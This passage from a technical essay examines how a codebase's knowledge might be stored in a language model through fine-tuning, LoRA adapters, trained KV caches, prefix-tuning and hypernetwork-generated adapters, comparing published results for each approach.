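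Allen-Zhu and Li studied this problem with invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023). They trained small models from scratch on one biography per person, then taught them to answer questions about half of the people. The models could recite the biographies of the other half but answered almost no questions about them. When the training data included each biography in several wordings and sentence orders, the models could answer most of the questions. Tarasov and colleagues' crammed vectors had a similar weakness, since the model could reproduce the stored text but mostly couldn't use it.

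Source code is an extreme case of information that appears in only one wording. A file usually defines a function once. Calls to it elsewhere repeat some of that information, but other facts, such as the purpose of a nightly job, may not be written down anywhere.

Models also learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model on some questions it could already answer and others whose answers were new to it. It learned the new answers much more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers about things it had known before. If the same is true of code, a model trained long enough to learn `close_invoice` might also become more likely to invent functions.

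Training can leave unwanted habits too. When Shen and colleagues used their model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it tried to call a "submit" command that existed only in its training setup. Giagnorio and colleagues found that training on a single developer's code made completions significantly worse for three of the 136 developers, sometimes because the model repeated a suggestion several times.

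### Turning the code into questions

Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers addresses the wording problem directly. A model reads the code, writes many questions about it and answers them. These pairs then replace or supplement the raw files as training data.

Yanuganti, Puri and colleagues tried this with a model and an adapter much like the ones an engineer might use for the billing system, in *Repository-Aware File Path Retrieval via Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025). They had a Qwen model write questions at several scales, from the contents of one file to the way modules interact. The answer to each question was a list of the relevant files. They then used two GPUs to train Qwen3-8B on these pairs with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each.

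On small and medium-sized repositories, the model named exactly the right set of files for up to 91% of the held-out questions. On PyTorch, which has 3,940 Python files, it found 59% of the relevant files. The paper describes the result as a compact index of the repository stored in the model's parameters.

This is the clearest attempt to teach single facts, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out questions came from the same generator as the training questions, and the repositories are well known. Flask has 94 code files, so choosing one takes under 7 bits, compared with the 40 bits assumed earlier for a function signature. File names often reveal the answer, and the prompt may have listed them, since Yanuganti and colleagues say the model learns to attend to certain names "in the list".

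Wolf, Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Key-Augmented Neural Triggers for Knowledge Sharing*, also generate their training data from the code. They add "knowledge anchors", short symbols that link a region of code to its role, to both the training data and the prompt. An anchor works rather like the function pointers of Todd and colleagues, in that a short symbol in the prompt refers to content in the weights, but here training has first put that content there.

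Synthetic data can also include conclusions that are not stated in the code. For example, a strong model could read all the callers of `close_invoice`, find the nightly job that breaks if the function stops raising an error, and write this up as a question and answer. The fine-tuned model then only has to learn the answer, not work it out from a dozen files. Work traces do something similar by recording the search itself. This helps only with questions that resemble the generated ones.

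### When the code changes

A fine-tuned model describes the code as it was on the day of training. If `close_invoice` later gains a third argument, the model has to be updated to give the new signature instead of the old one, without losing what it learned about the rest of the billing system.

Wolf, Rani and Gall (2026), in *Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension*, published in October 2026, built a training method around these requirements. They went through the history of 12 public Python projects and generated 255,295 questions and answers from the changes. About 41,000 of the questions have both a new answer and an old one that the change made wrong. Another 41,000 have answers that stayed the same, and the rest are about neighbouring code that the change shouldn't affect. They divided the history into ten periods and updated the model, GPT-OSS-20B, one period at a time.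 The training loss has three parts:

L = λ₁ · L_preference + λ₂ · L_new + λ₃ · L_retained

L_preference rewards the model for favouring the new answer over the old one more than a frozen reference model does. L_new trains it on the new answer in the ordinary way. L_retained does the same for a sample of answers that are still correct. The λs weight the terms. The questions about neighbouring code are used only for testing.

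The baselines were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, done either after every period or all at once at the end. Compared with these, the method's accuracy was 18% higher in relative terms on changed code, about one and a half times as high on neighbouring code, and twice as high on answers that had stayed the same. So training on what has changed evidently makes a model much less accurate on what hasn't, unless the training data covers that too.

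These figures are all ratios, so a doubled accuracy can still be low. But the questions are the most relevant test in these experiments, because about half of them involve relationships between parts of the code, the hardest of the three levels. Completion mostly tests conventions, and file retrieval tests single facts. Another language model graded the answers, and GPT-OSS had probably seen these projects too.

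This could explain some of the disappointment that Goedecke mentions. A company has to generate data, train the model, and check it for damage, then repeat the process after the next refactor. The fine-tuned model may do only a few percentage points better than a model that can open the files.

### Does the fine-tune have to be full?

None of these studies compared LoRA with a full fine-tune on the same model. Shen and colleagues changed all the weights, and Yanuganti and colleagues used an adapter. Giagnorio and colleagues changed all the weights of the T5 models but used LoRA for Code Llama. All of them reported gains.

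On other data, how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning depends on how much there is to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and maths, using up to about 20 billion tokens. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned substantially less than full fine-tuning but did less damage to the model's other abilities. The changes that full fine-tuning made to the weight matrices had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than a typical LoRA. This is good support for Goedecke's guess if a codebase provides close to 20 billion tokens of training data.

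Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. LoRA also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, even with the same number of parameters, so an adapter for the billing system should also cover the feed-forward blocks.

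The billing system contains 100,000 tokens, which is 1/200,000 the size of the largest training set Biderman and colleagues used.

### How big an adapter the billing system needs

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of many sizes on synthetic data to estimate how many facts a model can store. They found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At the 1 bit of surprise per token assumed earlier, the billing system contains 100,000 bits. If it were as unpredictable as the novels in the cramming experiments, it would contain about 310,000.

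| What is trained | Parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 LoRA on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 131,072 | 262,144 bits |
| A LoRA as big as the one for Code Llama | 40 million | 80 million bits |
| All the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 16 billion bits |

By this estimate, a LoRA on a single matrix could hold the billing system at 1 bit per token, and the 40-million-parameter LoRA would have 800 times the capacity it needs. The estimate comes from models trained from scratch, and an adapter on top of frozen weights may well store less. But even if the larger adapter stored only a hundredth as much per parameter, it would still have eight times the capacity it needs. So Goedecke is probably wrong that the fine-tune must be full, at least for storing facts.

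A full fine-tune is easier to justify for work traces. If each of the 8,000 traces filled the 32K-token limit, they would total more than 250 million tokens, over 2,500 times the size of the billing system. A model doesn't have to memorise a trace to benefit from it, but traces would exceed an adapter's capacity long before function signatures would.

For a codebase this small, showing the model each fact 1,000 times takes 100 million tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about three hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, running at 40% of its peak speed. At the $2 an hour that Shen and colleagues assume, the training would cost less than $10, which is less than the cost of writing the questions and checking the answers.

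Weights also store roughly as many bits per number as vectors do. Kuratov and colleagues stored 4,866 bits in a vector of 4,096 numbers, or about 1.2 bits per number. If the LoRA on one matrix can teach the model `close_invoice` and a steering vector of the same size (131,072 numbers) can't, the reason must be how the model uses the numbers in each.

For rank 16, the adapter's addition to the layer's output can be written out as

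ΔWx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + b₁₆(a₁₆·x)

Each b is a fixed vector, like a steering vector, and each a is a fixed pattern that the layer compares with the incoming activation x. The adapter amounts to 16 steering vectors at one place in the model whose strengths depend on the question, so the model can use different vectors for the two questions about the swapped functions. An ordinary steering vector is a single b whose strength is the same for every question.

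## Stores between a single vector and a full fine-tune

A KV cache can do much the same as that rank-16 adapter, and it leaves the weights alone. Each value in the cache acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the question. For one attention head of width d, with query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, the output is

Σ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Two entries in a single head are enough for the swapped functions if one key matches questions about payment, the other matches questions about cancelling, and each value pushes the output towards the correct name. If q·k/√d is 5 for the matching key and 0 for the other, the matching entry gets 99.3% of the attention that goes to the two entries.

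The trouble with an ordinary cache is its size, since the 6.6 billion numbers for the billing system are almost as many as the model has weights. But there is a lot of room between that and one vector:

| Store for the billing system | Numbers | How its effect depends on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | Only through the layers after it |
| 21 input vectors in front of the question | 86,016 | Attention weighs each position differently |
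| Steering vector with a part for each layer | 131,072 | Only through the layers after each part |
| Rank-16 LoRA on all the main matrices | 42 million | Each direction's strength depends on the activation |
| Adapter generated in one pass, rank 8 per 8,000 tokens | 61 million | Each direction's strength depends on the activation |
| Trained KV cache with 2,048 positions | 134 million | Attention weighs each position differently, separately at every layer |
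| Ordinary KV cache of all the code | 6.6 billion | The same as for the trained cache |
| All the weights | 8 billion | Any part of the computation can change |

(The adapter sizes assume feed-forward blocks 14,336 numbers wide on the inside, as in Llama-3.1-8B.)

### Training a small cache to replace a long text

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, trained short caches to do the work of long ones. They call such a cache a cartridge, and the training method self-study:

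1. Run the model on the first few hundred or few thousand tokens of the text, and keep their keys and values as a starting point. Their number sets the size of the cache.
2. Take a chunk of the text, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and show it to two copies of the model. One copy asks a question or makes a request about it, and the other responds.
3. Run the model over this conversation twice, once with the chunk in its context and once with the small cache in place of the chunk.
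4. Adjust the keys and values in the cache by gradient descent, so that the next-token probabilities in the second run come closer to those in the first. Repeat with new conversations.

The model's weights stay frozen throughout. For a conversation with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

Σ KL( p(xᵢ | chunk, x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(xᵢ | cache, x₁…xᵢ₋₁) )

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

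On LongHealth, which asks questions about long fictional patient records, Llama-3B did as well with a cache a tenth of the usual size as with all the records in its context. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, a cache a hundredth of the usual size matched full context, but this was measured by the probability the model assigned to the reference answers rather than the accuracy of its own answers. Across the benchmarks, the caches matched full context with 38.6 times less memory on average, so a GPU serving many users could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second.

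Self-study works on one chunk at a time, so the text can be longer than the context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues made a cache for Llama-8B, which can read only 128,000 tokens at once, from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers. With the cache, the model scored 11 points higher on a 100-point scale when translating Kalamang into English than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its context.

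With a cache of 2,048 positions, the billing system would take up about 270 megabytes instead of 13 gigabytes, and 2% as much of the context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a good cache for Llama-8B in about 30 minutes on eight H100s, which is four GPU-hours, or $8 at the price Shen and colleagues assumed. Short texts don't take much less compute. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) repeated the training with the original settings, which took about five H100-hours for a text of 7,000 tokens.

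Eyuboglu and colleagues hope for programming tools "that understand entire codebases", but their benchmarks contain no code.

### Why training on the raw text did worse

Before trying self-study, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained the cache on next-token prediction over the text itself. The model recalled a set of financial filings almost perfectly, with a cache 107 times smaller than usual. But it did badly on other kinds of questions about them, such as ones that required reasoning or combining information.

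Tarasov and colleagues' crammed vectors had the same fault, as did Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on one wording of each biography. In all three cases, the training rewarded only the continuation of a fixed text. A cache trained this way probably has keys that match the queries produced midway through reciting a filing, but not those produced at the end of a question.

Self-study changes both the training data and the training objective, and Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how much each contributes. With the same synthetic conversations, a cache trained to match the probabilities of the model that could see the chunk scored 33.5 on the Kalamang task, while one trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored 24.9. Matching probabilities provides more information at each position because it covers every possible next token. Variety in the conversations mattered nearly as much. The score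 was 24.1 with one kind of opening request and 32.0 with five, which included asking for a summary and asking for a possible use of the information.

For caches, changing the training was enough to make the stored text usable. The same might be true of crammed vectors or a steering vector, though a cache with thousands of positions has far more room to store the text in a usable form.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran self-study with a LoRA in place of the cache. When both were about 0.6 gigabytes, the cache scored 4.5 points higher on the Kalamang task. The LoRA also damaged unrelated knowledge more. The model's MMLU score fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, but only to 54.3% as the cache grew by nearly as much. However, *Cartridges++* (2026) aims to fix a problem with such caches, called "off-context derailment" in its title, so they may do more harm than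 the MMLU scores suggest.

### How small a cache for code could be

Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained a separate cache for each document in five collections, using Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of the example here. They then varied the size of the caches. These are the scores for three of the collections when the model had only the right document's cache:

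| What the model had | Patient records | Stories and articles | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 43.6% | 2.9% |
| Cache 100 times smaller | 77.3% | 76.4% | 23.0% |
| Cache 50 times smaller | 76.9% | 76.7% | 30.2% |
| Cache 10 times smaller | 80.1% | 77.6% | 50.7% |
| Cache 5 times smaller | 79.9% | 78.5% | 57.9% |
| Cache 2 times smaller | 81.1% | 78.6% | 62.7% |
| The document itself | 87.4% | 82.5% | 66.8% |

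Cache size hardly matters for the records and stories, but it matters a great deal for the company accounts, because the model has to find exact figures in tables and put them into a formula. The accounts questions are also not multiple-choice, so guessing doesn't help. Code is surely more like the accounts. If the billing system needed a cache a fifth of the usual size, it would take up 20,000 positions and 2.6 gigabytes. That is still a useful saving, but much less than a cache a fiftieth of the usual size would give.

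The synthetic questions were part of the problem. Hardalov and colleagues found that the original procedure produced questions mostly about the prose in the accounts and seldom about the figures in the tables. They instead had a larger model write 20 varied questions at a time, and drew more questions from longer documents. An engineer would likewise have to check that the questions covered every function, since a cache is unlikely to hold a function signature that no training conversation mentioned.

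Relations between files would probably be missing too. Each conversation comes from a chunk of at most 4,096 tokens, and `close_invoice` is in a different folder from the nightly job that depends on it. No conversation would connect the two unless someone put both in one chunk, for example by following calls between files to build the chunks.

Very large repositories also remain a problem. Django is 6.2 million tokens long, according to *Stratum* (2026), which proposes keeping an agent's memory of a repository outside the model. A cache 38.6 times smaller would still have about 160,000 positions, more than Llama-8B's context window can hold.

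### One cache per file

A single cache for the whole codebase would need retraining whenever someone edited a file. A separate cache for each file would avoid this, if the model could use several at once.

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a separate cache for each of four companies' annual reports, then joined the caches in pairs without further training. With a joined pair, the model gave coherent answers to questions that needed both reports, and assigned the reference answers a higher probability than it did with only one of the caches.

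Hardalov and colleagues first trained a cache for each patient separately. When they loaded all 20 caches together, accuracy fell to 26.0%, which is worse than with no records at all. They fixed this by sometimes adding other patients' caches as distractors during training. Accuracy with all 20 loaded was then 77.8%, almost the same as with only the correct patient's cache.

That result also shows that the model can find the relevant part of a trained cache. The caches were fixed and all loaded, so only the question could determine which patient's information the model used. When Hardalov and colleagues loaded a random subset instead, accuracy was 78% to 87% if the subset included the right patient and 27% to 31% if it didn't.

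For a large codebase, you would want to load only the relevant caches. Hardalov and colleagues picked them with an ordinary text search, and matched or beat retrieval of the text with a third to a quarter as many prompt tokens. But as with separate crammed vectors for each file, a system that can find the right cache could open the file instead, so the caches improve speed and memory use but don't add knowledge. And when someone edits a file, its new cache would need to be trained alongside some of the others, or it might interfere with them.

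### Shrinking the cache the model already has

Self-study produces a fitted store. Other methods compress the cache that the model computes when it reads the text, which is closer to Goedecke's idea of extracting the knowledge from the activations.

*The KV-Surgeon* (2026) deletes entries from each attention head's cache and adjusts the rest to keep the head's output close to what the full cache would produce. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* keeps a subset of the keys, refits their values, and adds a correction to each key's attention score to compensate for the missing entries. *Still* (2026) trains a network to shrink the cache in a single pass. *Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training* (2026) first fits a small cache to the attention outputs of the full one, then refines it on text that the model wrote with the document in its context.

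Extracted steering vectors lost the details because they were averaged over questions. These methods keep many separate entries instead, so the model can use the ones that match each new question.

### What a prefix cannot do

A trained cache is a form of prefix-tuning, an older technique that trains keys and values for invisible tokens in front of the prompt. It has a known limit, which Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out for a single attention layer. Suppose an attention head's output at some token would be t without the prefix. With a prefix of one position, it becomes

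t′ = (1 − m)t + m·b

where b is the prefix's value and m is the share of attention it takes. The question affects m but not b. The attention that goes to the rest of the prompt shrinks by the factor 1 − m everywhere, so its pattern stays the same. If a token attended most to a certain word before, it still attends more to that word than to anything else in the prompt. A longer prefix adds more directions like b, but it can't change the pattern either. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

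Petrov and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers. They trained one to sort digits into ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. A full fine-tune got 85% of the lists right and a prefix got none, because the model still looked for the smallest digits first. But a prefix could select among four tasks the model had already learned, with over 90% accuracy on each. It could also combine two of them, sorting a list and adding 1 to every digit, with 93% accuracy. It failed to teach a model a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. A LoRA with the same number of parameters got 92% on that task, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of parameters.

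Other work finds similar limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no trained prompt of any length can make a one-layer transformer reproduce certain pairs of examples. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a model learned to predict tosses of coins with random biases, but a trained prefix could not adapt it to a mixture of two particular coins.

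These limits are hardly an obstacle for the billing system. Code placed before a question is itself a prefix. Its keys and values follow the same equation and can't change the pattern of attention within the question, yet the model answers correctly. So some cache can make the model do whatever it can do with the code in its context, and the open question is how small that cache can be. Petrov and colleagues also point out that a prefix can change the attention pattern in later layers, though less freely than fine-tuning can.

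The limit would matter if the code required a skill the model lacks, such as reading billing rules that a company wrote in its own language, unlike any the model has seen. Petrov and colleagues expected prompts to fail to teach a model to translate into an unfamiliar language. The Kalamang results suggest that this is a little too pessimistic, at least for translation from one, but the scores, in the low thirties, are far below fluency.

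Petrov and colleagues made one observation that does count against caches. In the real prefixes they examined, the model spread its attention over the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so most of the available directions went unused. They suspect that a position's two jobs, attracting attention and supplying a useful direction, compete in training. The experiment with 20 patients suggests that self-study with distractors can overcome this. (Another way around the problem is to take the store out of attention altogether. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) replaces the prefix with a trained matrix, so its capacity no longer depends on the number of positions.)

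### Adapters generated in one pass

Self-study and ordinary LoRA training both need a new training run for every text. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. Once trained, it can turn any document into a LoRA.

The frozen model first processes the document. At each layer, the hypernetwork condenses the activations of all the document's tokens into eight vectors, and from these it produces a rank-8 addition to one matrix in the feed-forward block. It splits a long document into chunks of 8,000 tokens and stacks their additions, so the billing system would need 13 chunks and get an adapter of rank 104. As in self-study, the training goal is to match the model that has the document in its context, but here training adjusts the hypernetwork, using millions of texts with about ten questions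 each.

This is also a kind of extraction, since the adapter comes directly from the activations the model has after reading. But extracting the adapter requires a trained converter with 309 million parameters rather than a subtraction.

In a simple test, Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in a long irrelevant text and asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for it. With the adapter and no text, the model was almost always right for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times its context window. Questions about real documents were harder. On one set that requires combining several facts, these were the results, with scores relative to the same model with the document in its context:

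| How they made the adapter | Relative score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Training on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds |
| Training on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |
| Training on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 seconds |

Charakorn and colleagues expect training on hundreds or thousands of questions to outperform the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork's advantage is speed, which they say matters for active codebases. If someone changed `close_invoice`, a new adapter would be ready in about a second. They also suspect the adapter makes the model assume every question is about the document, which would be awkward for an engineer who sometimes asks about something else.

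Later generators score higher but have not closed the gap. The method in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) produces the whole adapter jointly instead of layer by layer. It beats earlier hypernetworks at answering questions about documents but still does worse than a model that can read the text. The *Internalizer* (2026) generates adapters for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model Goedecke was writing about. For new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's first choice was the right next token 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This measures recitation under teacher forcing, which the cramming experiments showed can be a poor guide to how well a model answers questions, and the method has not yet been tested on real tasks.

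### Adapters generated from repositories

Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code2LoRA*, did the same for code. They collected 604 Python repositories and tested whether a model could complete the assertions in their test files, which state what value a piece of code should produce. The prompt contained the test up to that point but not the code under test. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. The table shows how often its completion matched the original exactly:

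| Method | New repositories | Repositories seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 45.7% | 46.8% |
| Retrieved code in the prompt | 47.6% | 48.0% |
| Definitions found through imports, in the prompt | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| One LoRA for all repositories | 47.4% | 50.4% |
| Full fine-tune on all repositories | 51.4% | 55.9% |
| A separate LoRA trained on each repository | – | 64.0% |
| Generated LoRA | 63.8% | 66.2% |

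A generated adapter did slightly better than one trained on the repository, and did almost as well on repositories that the hypernetwork wasn't trained on. It also did better than a full fine-tune, though all the repositories shared that one fine-tune.

Another model first turns each file into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the method then combines these vectors into 2,048 numbers for the whole repository, which in some cases contains millions of tokens of code. That is half as many numbers as in one steering vector for the 8-billion-parameter model. The hypernetwork receives only these 2,048 numbers and expands them into an adapter with about 660,000 entries.

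A summary that small can't hold the signatures of a large codebase, but it could well hold what kind of project it is and how its developers write tests, and the hypernetwork can supply what usually goes with that. The gains therefore probably come mostly from conventions. On tests taken from the change history of 92 repositories created after the training data ends, the generated adapter scored 72.2% and the single LoRA for all repositories scored 72.3%, so information about the specific repository didn't improve the score there.

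The comparison with prompting is also limited. The retrieval baseline in the table supplied at most 1,536 tokens, and Hotsko and colleagues did not test a model that could read the whole repository. They acknowledge that better search might narrow the gap.

A second version of the hypernetwork handles code changes by keeping a running summary of the repository and updating it with each change, which takes far less compute than rereading everything. On new repositories, it scored 60.3% on tests taken from the history of changes, compared with 55.7% for an adapter made from a single snapshot and 55.1% for the shared LoRA. Its lead over the shared LoRA grew from about 3.5 points early in a repository's history to about 6 points later on.

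People now also generate adapters from inputs other than text the model is meant to remember. *vSFT* (2026) mentions a follow-up that turns an agent's written skills into adapters. *vSFT* itself uses a hypernetwork to update an agent from a supervisor's spoken or written corrections.

### Which store is closest to the "very large steering vector"?

The trained KV cache comes closest. It leaves the weights frozen, consists of the same kind of numbers the model computes when it reads the code, and can be loaded for one request and left out of the next. With 2,048 positions, it has 1,024 times as many numbers as a steering vector with a part for each layer.

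This store differs from what Goedecke described in two ways. First, the question determines how strongly each value acts, so the store isn't one fixed vector, and that is probably why it works. Second, it stays in what he calls working memory, because the model still attends to it as it would to text, though there is much less of it. A generated adapter moves the knowledge into implicit memory, as he wanted, and takes up no context, but it does so by changing the weights.

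These results also count against his guess about a full fine-tune. Eyuboglu and colleagues got a frozen model to answer varied questions about texts longer than the billing system, using a cache about a fiftieth the size of the model's weights. The nearest evidence for code comes from the company accounts, where the same method kept most of the exact figures only with a much larger cache.
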